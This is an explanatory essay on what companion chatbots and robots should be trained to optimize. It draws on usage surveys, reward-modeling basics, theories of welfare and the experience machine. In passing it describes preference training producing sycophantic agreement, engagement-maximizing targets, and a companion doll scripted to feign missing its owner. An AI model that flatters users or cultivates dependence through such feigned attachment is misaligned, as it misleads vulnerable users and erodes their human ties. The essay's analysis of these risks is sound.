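# What companion AI should be trained to optimize: reported wellbeing, physiological markers, human connection or autonomy

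## What a companion system is and what it means to give it a target

A companion system is a chatbot or robot that people use for company or emotional support. Millions of people now talk to one about their day, their health or their marriage, and some of them describe it as a friend. Developers train these systems to raise a number, and giving a system a target means deciding what that number should measure. It could measure how users say they feel, how their bodies respond, how much contact they have with other people, or how much control they have over their own lives. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another, so the choice affects users even when the training works as planned.

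### Three kinds of system and who uses them

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots that users talk to as friends, confidants or partners. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and help with work, but many users also talk to them about their troubles. Social robots are physical companions, which their makers sell mostly for older people. Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026) describes Hyodol, a doll that converses through ChatGPT and a set of scripts and reminds its owner to eat and take medicine, and ElliQ, a lamp-like device used in the United States. Simpler robots, such as the Joy for All pets, make animal sounds and respond to touch.

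General assistants account for most of this use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults about the past year. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and 8% of the whole sample had done so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had used AI this way, 68% used general-purpose AI and 5% used products designed for companionship. The American pattern is similar. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 83% of the people classed as companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. A decision about how to train ChatGPT therefore probably affects more people seeking company than any decision at a specialist app.

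Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for companionship run from 4% to 35%, and much of the spread seems to come from the wording of the question. According to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reported 27% of adult internet users, but it counted anyone who had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes, the most common of which was amusement. Only a fifth of that group had turned to AI for company when lonely, which is about 5% of internet users and close to Pew's figure. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) is harder to reconcile with these figures, since 35% of its 1,000 respondents had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. Some of them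 were presumably thinking of a general assistant.

Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular language model users in Britain used the models for personal and emotional support, and a quarter used them at least occasionally for meaningful conversation. These are percentages of regular users, not of all adults.

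Use varies more by age than by country. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 20% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Teenagers use these systems even more. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025) cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media, in which just over half of US teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month and 13% used them daily. In slides on the survey, Robb counts 758 users among 1,060 teenagers. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion.

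Older people use companion robots too, though the counts come from the companies that sell them. Hyodol's maker says about 14,500 of its dolls are in use in South Korea, Malay Mail reports. Ageless Innovation announced 750,000 "adoptions" of its Joy for All robotic pets (Santé log, *Robotic Companion Pets from Ageless Innovation Reach 750,000 Adoptions*). Local governments in South Korea hand out many of the Hyodol dolls through welfare programs, so the person who lives with a doll often didn't choose it.

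### Target, proxy, reward and held-out measure

People who ask what a companion system "optimizes" may mean any of four things. One is its target, the benefit the developer intends the system to bring its user. For example, if a developer sells a companion app to older people who live alone and wants them to be less lonely, the target is less loneliness.

Nobody can observe loneliness directly, so after each conversation the app asks users to rate, from 1 to 5, how much less alone they feel than before. The answer is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. Training needs a score for every reply the system might produce, including replies no user has seen, so the developer computes one. It might be the answer a statistical model predicts the user would give, minus a penalty for rambling. This score is the reward, the number that training pushes up. Every three months,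 a researcher phones a sample of users and gives them a standard loneliness questionnaire. The results are a held-out measure because the developer uses them to check the system but never to train it.

Each step can fail for a different reason. Users may tap 5 out of politeness, which makes the rating a poor proxy. The statistical model may overrate an odd style of reply that real users would dislike, which is a fault in the reward. The quarterly questionnaire can expose both problems, provided that lonelier users do not drop out of the sample. Even then, it cannot show whether the developer should have chosen a target other than loneliness.

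Published results often report different kinds of measures together. In a pilot of ElliQ by the New York State Office for the Aging, 94% of clients using the device reported feeling less lonely, and users averaged more than 30 interactions a day, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Becoming the New Companion for Aging Americans*. The 94% is a proxy for relief from loneliness. The interaction count measures engagement, meaning how much people use a system, and is good news only to someone who already believes that using ElliQ is good for its owner.

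Designers can also give a companion system a target without training it. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company behind Hyodol, told AFP that older Koreans feel a deep emptiness when they sense that nobody needs them any more. Her company therefore wrote the doll's character to depend on its owner. When the owner comes home, the doll's greeting includes the line "I waited for you all day."

### How training changes a chatbot

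A chatbot starts out as a language model trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it has no settled tendency to be helpful, kind or brief. Engineers give it such tendencies in the next stage, called post-training.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two or more candidate replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Companies can also collect judgments from ordinary users through thumbs-up buttons or ratings. People can't judge every reply a chatbot might give, so engineers use these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge a reply to a given message and expresses the prediction as a number. The chatbot then generates replies to many messages, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the chatbot's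 parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Engineers repeat this process many times. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the chatbot. The system generates several replies to each message and shows the user only the one with the highest score. This filtering is easy to switch off, but while it runs, it shifts what users read in the same direction as training would.

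In principle, training could use any measure, such as a wristband reading or a count of phone calls to friends, in place of a rater's choice between two replies. The practical obstacle is that these measures can take months to change. A user who is less lonely in June than in March may have read two thousand replies in between, and the June result doesn't show which of them helped. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper calling for chatbots to offer an optional mode built around long-term wellbeing, argues that this problem drives developers toward plentiful, immediate signals, such as which reply a rater liked better within a single session.

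They expect preference training to produce sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not justify, because people tend to rate agreement highly in the moment. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. This result is consistent with that explanation, but the survey cannot show that preference training is the cause.

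### Loneliness, isolation and the difference time makes

Loneliness is the felt gap between the social contact a person has and the contact they want. Social isolation means having few contacts, whether or not the person minds. A widower whose children visit every week may still be lonely. Researchers measure loneliness with questionnaires and isolation by counting contacts. NextShark's *Adults aged 45 and older are getting lonelier, survey shows* reports that 40% of Americans in that age group met the threshold for loneliness on a 20-item scale in 2025, up from 35% in 2018. Living alone is a weak indicator of either loneliness or isolation. *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026), a Korea Herald article, reports that 22.1% of older Koreans live alone, but this figure doesn't show how many of them feel lonely.

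Loneliness is a gap between the contact people want and the contact they have, so a companion system could reduce it either by leading someone to see more people or by leaving them wanting people less. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old whom AFP interviewed, prefers her Hyodol to human company because, she said, nothing is harder at her age than being hurt by people. Yoon Jae-duk, who has a robot called Dasom, told the Korea Herald that his conversations at senior centers rarely last long and that he wants to get home quickly to talk with it. Both might score as less lonely on a questionnaire while seeing other people no more than before, or even less. A nurse who recommends Hyodol to patients told AFP that she had seen it ease depression, but that she worried families would visit less once they felt a device was looking after their parents. These are individual accounts and can't show how common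 either effect is.

Mood just after a conversation should be distinguished from wellbeing over months. In the American survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after interacting with AI, and 16% said they often or sometimes feel worse, but those answers concern only the minutes or hours afterward. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 adults to versions of one language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each person talked with the assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. A developer who trained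 on the early ratings would have overestimated both how much people would continue to like the warmer versions and how much those versions helped them. The participants were a cross-section of the public who had not sought out a companion, so the results may not apply to very lonely users. They also may not hold over a year of use.

Wellbeing differs from mood partly in the length of time it covers and partly in its content. Anderson and colleagues define wellbeing by a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer run, and they point out that an athlete in physical discomfort, or a woman in labor, may be doing well in this sense. Theories of welfare disagree about whether anything besides feelings matters. Someone who thinks only feelings matter could accept the longer period but reject the rest of the definition, and would measure wellbeing by adding up a year's worth of moods.

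### The candidates

Six candidates for the target come up repeatedly, each with its usual proxy and its own delay.

| Candidate | Typical proxy | Time needed to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Messages sent, minutes of use, return visits | Seconds to days |
| Approval | A thumbs-up, or a choice between two replies | Seconds |
| Reported wellbeing | A mood rating after a chat; a questionnaire on loneliness or life satisfaction | Minutes for mood; weeks to months for the questionnaire |
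| Physiological markers | Heart-rate variability, stress hormones, sleep | Minutes to weeks |
| Human connection | Calls, visits and time spent with other people | Weeks to months |
| Autonomy | Whether users later stand by their choices, and can stop using the system without distress | Months or longer |

Engagement and approval are on the list because a developer who doesn't deliberately choose a target is likely to end up with one of them. Hardly anyone would claim that sending messages or pressing a thumbs-up is good for a person in itself, but both are easy to record and available almost immediately. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and retention goals give companies a further reason to favor continued use.

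The possible targets can favor different behavior. Suppose Ruth, who is 74 and lives alone, feels better after every chat with her companion system but phones her sister a little less each month. A reward based on her time in the app, her thumbs-up or her mood after a chat would reinforce what the system already does, while a reward based on her calls would push it to change. Her heart rate might show calmer evenings or little difference. Whether her autonomy has suffered depends on things the app doesn't record. She may have found her sister tiring for forty years and be glad to call less often, or the calls may have lapsed without her deciding anything. With better instruments, the developer could learn how she feels, whom she talks to and for how long, but would still need a view about what is good for her before calling the system a success.

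## Deciding what makes a life go well: theories of welfare

Philosophers use "wellbeing" or "welfare" for whatever is good for a person in itself. Pleasure and friendship might be good in this way, whereas money is good only for what it buys. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of welfare into three kinds. Hedonists hold that the best life is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses the same division, although life-satisfaction views and hybrids don't fit neatly into it.

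Experts disagree about what makes a life go well, so a developer can't simply adopt their answer. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, a 2020 poll of philosophers, 53% of the 967 who answered the question accepted or leaned toward an objective list, 19% toward desire satisfaction and 13% toward hedonism. A quarter gave some other answer. In 2008, the philosopher Daniel Haybron had called desire satisfaction the dominant account among economists and philosophers (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

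### Hedonism

Jeremy Bentham held that a life is better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains, and he measured an experience mainly by how intense it is and how long it lasts. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit someone who never enjoyed it or anything it led to.

Critics of hedonism complain that eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo have no feeling in common that we could add up. Roger Crisp, who defends hedonism, answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* that colors also differ greatly but are all still colors. Parfit suggests that experiences count as pleasures because the person having them wants them. A hedonist who accepted this would measure whether people want the experiences they are having. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment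 than be confusedly euphoric. On Parfit's version, the refusal made his life go better, although any mood rating would have been very low.

A second difficulty for hedonism is that if only the amount of pleasure matters, an oyster with a faint, steady pleasure would have a better life than any human, provided it lived long enough. Some hedonists accept this conclusion, but John Stuart Mill rejected it. He argued that some pleasures are better in quality than others, and that people who know both kinds would confirm this by their choices. The usual reply is that if a pleasure is better because it is nobler, then something besides pleasantness has value, and Mill has given up hedonism.

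### The experience machine, premise by premise

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like. A woman using it would float in a tank with electrodes on her brain, believing that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, with no memory of plugging in. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody outside would need her. Nozick thought we would refuse to spend our lives this way because we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them, and to be a certain sort of person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents the most convincing version of the argument as an inference to the best explanation.

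1. Most people who think about the machine would refuse it.
2. They refuse because they care about living in reality for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of so many people caring about this is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
4. If contact with reality is good in itself, then two lives can feel the same and differ in how well they go, so hedonism is false.

Most respondents refuse to enter the experience machine, but the size of the majority varies with the wording. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) found that 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality. In PhilPeople's poll of philosophers, 77% would not enter and 13% would, though the organizers wondered in *Editors' thoughts* whether they should have asked what is rational instead. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) gave 140 American adults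 a tidier version of the scenario and told them to consider only what was best for themselves, and 42% said they should accept.

People's reasons for refusing are much harder to establish. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's first study gave reasons that contradicted the thought experiment's assumptions, such as a fear that the machine might fail. Felipe De Brigard suspected that people prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. He told students that they had been living in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose to leave when he said nothing about their real lives, 13% when the real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. People who valued reality above all else should have chosen to leave for the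 life in Monaco. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as another possible cause of the original refusals.

These numbers are weak evidence. Only 24 students answered each version, so the 54% and the 50% differ by a single person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13% from the prison version, in which hardly anyone would want to leave the machine, however much they valued reality. Reversing the case also makes the machine the status quo, so status quo bias now favors staying in it.

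Weijers tried to remove status quo bias in both directions. He described a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. He then asked which life Boris should choose from now on. Just under 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original scenario. In later slides, Weijers attributes 12 points of this roughly 40-point rise to neutralizing the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions. On this evidence, status quo bias is real but explains less than a third of the rise.

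Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that Boris would also have far more fun in the machine, so someone who thinks reality matters could still think the extra pleasure matters more. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. Participants could not answer that the lives were equally good, and anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism would choose the real life because they would lose no happiness by doing so. Rowland had asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference, which partly answers the first objection. It doesn't answer the second, because people who choose reality when they lose no happiness may still value it very little.

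Many people who refuse to plug in may do so to stay with their family and friends rather than to stay in reality. When Weijers told a further 101 adults that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, the share who said they should plug in rose from 42% to 68%.

Hedonists have a different reply to the third step, which Crisp considers their best. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to miss it, and those who believe that novels and friendships are worthwhile in themselves get more pleasure from them. We would therefore have the intuition that reality matters even if hedonism were true. A hedonist can accept that we have this intuition, but much the same argument could explain away the conviction that pleasure is good. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that both camps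 have misread these cases and that the cases don't elicit judgments about what is good for a person.

I don't think these surveys refute or vindicate hedonism. The respondents seem to value both pleasure and reality, and to be willing to trade one for the other.

Ruth's situation is much milder than being in the tank. She knows she is talking to an AI, and she can put it down and go out. Nozick allowed that the experience machine's pleasures might be acceptable in limited doses. His argument applies to Ruth more directly if her pleasure rests on a false belief, such as that the system misses her when she is away. He asks whether we would want our children to enjoy a lifetime of love and admiration that was all pretense, and few parents would want that.

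### Desire theories

Desire theorists can easily explain why people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. People who want to write a novel, for example, usually want to actually write it, and the machine would only make it seem to them that they had. Desire theories also never count something as good for a person who has no interest in it, because they define her good as getting what she wants.

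Economists had a more practical reason to like the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that pleasure is hard to observe, whereas choices are public and seem to reveal what people want. A company that counts every opened chat as a satisfied desire reasons the same way. But people can be disposed to do something without wanting to. Chris Heathwood, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, argues that only genuine attraction counts toward wellbeing. Someone may reach for her phone forty times a day without feeling that attraction.

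Parfit imagines that someone injects you with a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves you with a very strong desire for another dose each morning, and that you will always have a free supply. If welfare is the sum of fulfilled desires, the injection benefits you greatly, because it gives you thousands of strong desires and the means to fulfill them all. Parfit thinks this absurd. We can't fix the sum by ignoring every desire a person would rather not have, since someone in agony would rather not have the desire for it to stop, and that desire surely counts. He prefers to count only global desires, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Your global desires would be not to become an addict and, later, to be cured. A companion system that creates a daily wish to talk and then grants it raises the sum of fulfilled desires in the same way, so a global desire theorist would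 give its message counts no weight.

Global desires can rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who grew up in a monastery, has no idea what life outside is like, and chooses to stay. Informed-desire theorists therefore ask what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts. Peter Railton imagines an idealized adviser, who is the person herself with full and vivid knowledge of her situation, and asks what that adviser would want her actual self to want.

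John Rawls supplied the standard objection to desire theory by imagining a gifted mathematician who knows all her options and still wants above all to count blades of grass. If desire theory is right, counting grass is the best life for her, and some philosophers accept that. Others conclude that desire theorists have the explanation backward, and that we want to write a great novel because we think it is worth doing.

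People also desire things other than experiences. Parfit describes an exile who wanted above all to be a good parent and never learns that his children's lives have gone wrong because of his mistakes. On the version of the theory that counts all desires about one's own life, this is bad for him. Likewise, if Ruth wants to be a good sister and her sister is quietly hurt by the silence, Ruth's life is going worse than she knows, and her answers to a questionnaire won't show it.

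### Life satisfaction and adaptive preferences

Life-satisfaction theories hold that a person's life goes well when she looks at it as a whole and judges that it is going well by her own standards. The view is attractive because it doesn't impose anyone else's standards on her. L. W. Sumner, who gave the view its best-known philosophical defense in 1996, added that the satisfaction must be informed and autonomous. A deceived husband's contentment therefore does not settle whether his life is going well, and neither does contentment produced by indoctrination. Some critics reply that judging one's life satisfactory is just judging that one's global desires are being met, which would make this a version of desire theory.

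Both kinds of theory have trouble with adaptive preferences. People often stop wanting what they can't get. Jon Elster's classic study, *Sour Grapes*, is named after Aesop's fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the point to poverty and the subordination of women. Someone who has learned to expect little may report that she is satisfied, and if satisfaction is all that matters, her life needs no improvement.

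Companion systems make this problem worse because they can help form the preferences by which their developers later judge them. Bang Chun-ja, for example, prefers her Hyodol doll to people who might hurt her. Her satisfaction score would be the same whether she knows from long experience what suits her or would want friends again if she met kinder people.

Adaptation isn't always a mistake. An old climber who comes to love gardening has adapted sensibly, and it would be insulting to discount his pleasure in it. Elster distinguished people who deliberately reshape their wishes from people whose wishes shrink without their noticing, and this seems to be the relevant difference. Parfit adds a test that considers what a person would have preferred in the other life as well as what she prefers in this one, since she may be glad of the life she has and yet would have been far gladder of another.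 Adaptation worries a hedonist less, because if lowering her hopes really has made Bang happier, then she is better off. But the hedonist must still ask whether good company would have made her even happier.

### Objective lists, flourishing and hybrids

On an objective-list theory, the deceived husband's life goes worse because it lacks love, and the grass-counter's because it lacks achievement, whatever they feel or want. But the lists differ. Parfit's sample of goods includes knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his bads include being deceived or manipulated. John Finnis names life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. A developer who followed Finnis would find friendship under sociability, but Parfit's sample, taken literally, has no entry for it.

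Crisp says that we decide what belongs on a list by reflective judgment, and that hedonists and desire theorists rely on it too. The more common complaint is that lists are elitist, because they imply that opera could be good for someone who is bored by it and doesn't want it. Guy Fletcher tries to avoid this by listing goods, such as friendship and achievement, that a person can't have without caring about something. A list can also include autonomy. A view about what is good for Ruth does not by itself give anyone permission to impose it on her.

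Aristotelians try to explain why the items on the list belong together. They hold that a good human life consists in exercising well the capacities characteristic of human beings, above all reasoning. One objection is that someone could excel as a human being without having a life that is good for them. Nussbaum's version concerns capabilities, which are real opportunities to do and be certain things, including to form attachments and to live with and for others. She proposed it chiefly as a standard for governments, but it is useful here because it distinguishes a woman who could easily see friends but prefers a quiet evening from one who no longer has friends she could see. Only the first has the capability, even if the two spend identical evenings.

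Parfit ends with a hybrid theory. Hedonists observe that knowledge without any enjoyment seems worthless and infer that all the value comes from the enjoyment. He replies that a whole can be worth more than its parts taken separately. Perhaps what is good for people is to have knowledge or mutual love while strongly wanting it, and either half alone is worth little or nothing. The hybrid escapes the charge of elitism and can explain what is missing in the tank. But if pleasure without a worthy object has no value, then a dying woman's enjoyment of morphine does her no good beyond the pain it removes, which is hard to believe.

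### Ruth's case under each theory

Ruth's chats with the system cheer her up, but she calls her sister less often. The verdicts below compare this life with the one she would have had without the system.

| Theory | Verdict on Ruth | A fact that would change it | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Better off if she feels better over the whole week | The calls used to cheer her for days, and the chats do so for minutes | Mood at random moments, over months |
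| Life satisfaction | Better off if she judges her life to be going better | She has misunderstood what the system is, or has lowered her standards without noticing | A life-satisfaction questionnaire, plus a check on what she believes |
| Actual desires | Better off if her life is closer to the one she wants | She wants to stay close to her sister | Goals that she states in advance and reviews later |
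| Informed desires | Better off if she would choose this life knowing both | After a month of regular calls she would want to keep them | Her choice after trying both |
| Objective list | Worse off in one respect, because she has less of a close relationship | The sister bullies her, or new friends have filled the gap | Time with other people, and how those relationships are going |
| Flourishing | Worse off if she is losing the ability or opportunity to keep close ties | She can still see people easily and spends the time on something worthwhile | Whether she could see people if she wanted to; a questionnaire covering several areas of life |
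| Hybrid | Worse off if she valued the calls that she has lost | She dreaded them | Contact with people that she also enjoys |

The last column does not include a mood rating taken just after a chat, which is the easiest of all these things to collect. Even a hedonist should distrust that rating, because it leaves out the rest of Ruth's week. The column also omits physiological markers. A hedonist might use them as evidence of how she feels, and a list theorist who counts health might use them as evidence of her health, but none of these theorists thinks a steady heart rate is good for her in itself.

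### Where the theories agree and where they cannot

In many ordinary cases the choice of theory hardly matters. Prolonged misery is bad on nearly any view, since it hurts, people want it to end, and it prevents them from doing much else. Unwanted solitude is bad too, because it is painful, frustrates a desire, and means lacking something that appears on most lists of what is good for people. If Ruth says after a year that she wishes she had never started using the system, every theorist has reason to take notice.

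A developer can learn much less from the absence of regret. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, and being glad of his choice either way. If his lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other. The same doubt applies to a survey in which few users regret using their companion system, because they might have been just as glad, or much gladder, if they had spent the year differently.

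The theories disagree about whether a contented user with no human ties is doing well. Suppose a man talks to his companion system every day, sleeps well, sees nobody and wants to see nobody. He has hedonic goods, which are a matter of feeling well. He seems to lack relational goods, which depend on how he stands in relation to others, unless a bond with a machine counts. A hedonist will say that he is doing well, provided other people would not have made him happier. An actual-desire theorist will also say that he is doing well. An informed-desire theorist will ask whether he has ever had a good friend, and what he would choose if he had. Most list theorists will say that his life lacks something important, whatever his answers. A hybrid theorist will agree, but will add that company he disliked would not improve it.

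Better measurement would help with some of this. A trial might show that men like him become happier when they join a walking group, and then the hedonist and the list theorist would give the same advice. If it showed that they are equally happy either way, the two would still disagree, and more data could not settle it. Weijers's results slightly support the contented man, since two-thirds of respondents thought the machine was the better choice for themselves once family and friends were out of reach. But they were imagining that they had already lost everyone, and a person who starts using a companion system may still have a sister he could phone.

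### Choosing a target without settling the theory

A developer has to choose what to train the system to optimize before philosophers agree on a theory of welfare, if they ever do. One approach is to pick the theory that seems most likely to be true and ignore the rest. This is simple, but a developer who is 40% confident in a theory would then act as if she were certain of it.

Sometimes no trade-off is necessary. Suppose two versions of Ruth's system leave her equally cheerful, and with one of them she also keeps up with her sister. A developer with any doubt about hedonism has a reason to prefer that version, just as Rowland's respondents may have treated reality as a bonus that required no sacrifice. Ruth's contact with her sister involves no sacrifice only if no plausible theory counts it as a loss. If Ruth has decided to see less of her sister and resents the system's reminders to keep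 in touch, a desire theorist will count those reminders against the system.

Where there is a trade-off, the developer could weight each theory by her confidence in it. Suppose she gives hedonism 40% and an objective list 60%. A soothing version of the system beats a sociable one by 3 units of pleasure, and the sociable version beats the soothing one by 2 units of friendship. The two versions then tie, because 0.4 × 3 and 0.6 × 2 both equal 1.2. But this result depends on the exchange rate between pleasure and friendship, which neither theory supplies. If the developer halves the size of the friendship unit, the same advantage in friendship counts as 4 units, and the sociable version wins by 2.4 to 1.2 even though her confidence in each theory hasn't changed.

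A hedonist may also object in principle that a developer who gives some weight to pleasure, some to fulfilled desires and some to friendship is using something very like an objective list and has set hedonism aside without arguing against it. The developer can reply that her weights express doubt about which theory is right. If she became certain of hedonism, her weight on friendship for its own sake would fall to zero, whereas a list theorist's would stay the same. The reply is correct, but it won't satisfy the hedonist much, because until the developer becomes certain, she and the list theorist may train exactly the same system. Taking the weights from a poll of philosophers doesn't help either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many of them may reject the experience machine partly because they learned to from textbooks.

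Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI systems should support human flourishing but not treat wellbeing as a single objective to maximize. They propose instead that users and communities decide which goals a system pursues. A user might authorize it to hold her to her longer-term aims. This gives Ruth a say that a weighted formula does not, and it reduces the risk of paternalism. But because the proposal gives great weight to what people want on reflection, it favors desire theories and list theories that include autonomy. It also doesn't solve the problem of adaptive preferences, since the contented man with no human ties would presumably ask the system to help him keep living that way.

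## Whether a bond with a machine can be good in itself

The contented man who talks to his companion system and sees nobody lacks relational goods only if his bond with the system isn't one. If the bond is good for him in itself, as a friendship is, then the hours he spends on it are part of what the system's developer hoped to achieve. Otherwise, those hours matter only for their effects, such as a better mood or sounder sleep. A hedonist doesn't need to settle this question, but anyone who thinks friendship is good in itself has to answer it before deciding whether a year of daily chats is a success.

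### The deception objection

Sony advertised its robot dog AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts," and some researchers proposed robot pets as company for lonely older people. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, calls this plan misguided and unethical. He argues that a dog is good company partly because it is glad to see its owner and shares experiences with her, whereas a robot has no experiences to share. She could therefore love a robot as she would a dog only by believing, consciously or not, that it loved her back. Sparrow thinks we have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that affection based on this mistake is excessively sentimental and adds nothing to a life. He judges manufacturers more harshly, arguing that they do wrong if they intend or foresee the mistake. He does not object to a robot dog that people enjoy as they enjoy television.

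*In the Hands of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) extended the objection to robot carers and connected it to welfare. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that most of us want to be loved, not merely to believe that we are, which is also why most of us would refuse Nozick's experience machine. They conclude that a robot that makes people happier only by deceiving them harms them. Their argument doesn't fully support this conclusion, because if nobody loved the owner before the robot arrived, her desire for love was already unfulfilled. The robot makes her worse off only if the false belief stops her looking for company elsewhere, or if being deceived is bad for her in itself, as it is on Parfit's sample list.

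Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers, calls what chatbots offer "pretend empathy," a phrase Lott and Hasselberger (2025) quote in their case against machine friendship, *With Friends Like These*. This complaint can hold even when the user isn't fooled. A widow may know that her chatbot has never lost anyone, but knowing this doesn't make its condolences any more sincere. Sparrow and Sparrow similarly argue that sometimes the only fitting response to a friend's suffering is to acknowledge that we could suffer in the same way, which a machine that can't fall ill or grieve is unable to do.

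### Users who are not fooled

People feel emotions toward many things that they know have no feelings. *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?* (Weber-Guskar, 2021) describes Cheng, a man who has a job and friends and lives with a hologram called Azuma. She messages him during the day to say that she looks forward to his coming home. Cheng needn't believe this. He may perceive her imaginatively, as a reader perceives a character in a novel, and we don't accuse readers of deluding themselves. Rodogno's *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* also uses our emotions toward fiction to reject Sparrow's charge of sentimentality. According to a summary by Lancaster University, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compares bonds with robots to those that children form with teddy bears and adults form with pets and favorite gadgets.

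Sparrow replies that someone who knows her pet is a robot and still loves it as she would a dog must hold the mistaken belief subconsciously. This claim is hard to test, because he treats the affection as proof of the belief. Strong feeling also doesn't seem to require such a belief, since a reader who weeps for Anna Karenina presumably doesn't believe, even subconsciously, that she existed.

The little evidence there is suggests that most people don't think machines have minds, but that this belief affects how close people think they could become to one. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* reports that fewer than 10% of AIBO owners who discussed their feelings online thought that the robot had rights or could be blamed for misbehaving. In an experiment reported in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), people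 recruited at fairs, shops and a museum talked with a Replika character for 15 minutes. Beforehand, they rated AI's capacity to feel at 2.3 on average on a seven-point scale. Those who gave higher ratings also saw more potential for closeness with the character. This correlation could lend some support to Sparrow's argument. But these were first meetings, and people who have used a companion system for a year may differ.

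Weber-Guskar admits that the comparison with fiction is imperfect. A novel ends, and Anna Karenina does the same thing whatever the reader feels, whereas Azuma replies to Cheng every day for years. Imagining on that scale may be hard to tell from self-deception. The comparison also weakens the case for machine friendship, because if Cheng only imagines that Azuma cares about him, he has an imaginary friend. Hornsby accepts this in a thesis on human-robot friendship, arguing that users who believe they are friends with a robot are deluded, and that users who make-believe are playing a game of friendship. The game may be well worth playing, but it isn't the relational good the developer hoped to count.

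### Ruth, who knows, and Walter, who doesn't

Ruth knows that her companion system is a language model. If it tells her that it has been thinking about her all afternoon, she may enjoy the line as she would enjoy one in a play, or she may half believe it. Weber-Guskar notes that the philosopher Oliver Bendel wants companion robots to remind their users from time to time that they are machines. Such reminders could also test whether Ruth's pleasure depends on a mistaken belief. If her weeks are as pleasant with them as without, it doesn't, and Sparrow's objection doesn't apply to her. Her mood at the moment of the reminder would be a poor guide, because an interruption can spoil the experience even for someone who isn't deceived, as when a stranger in the cinema points out that the hero is an actor.

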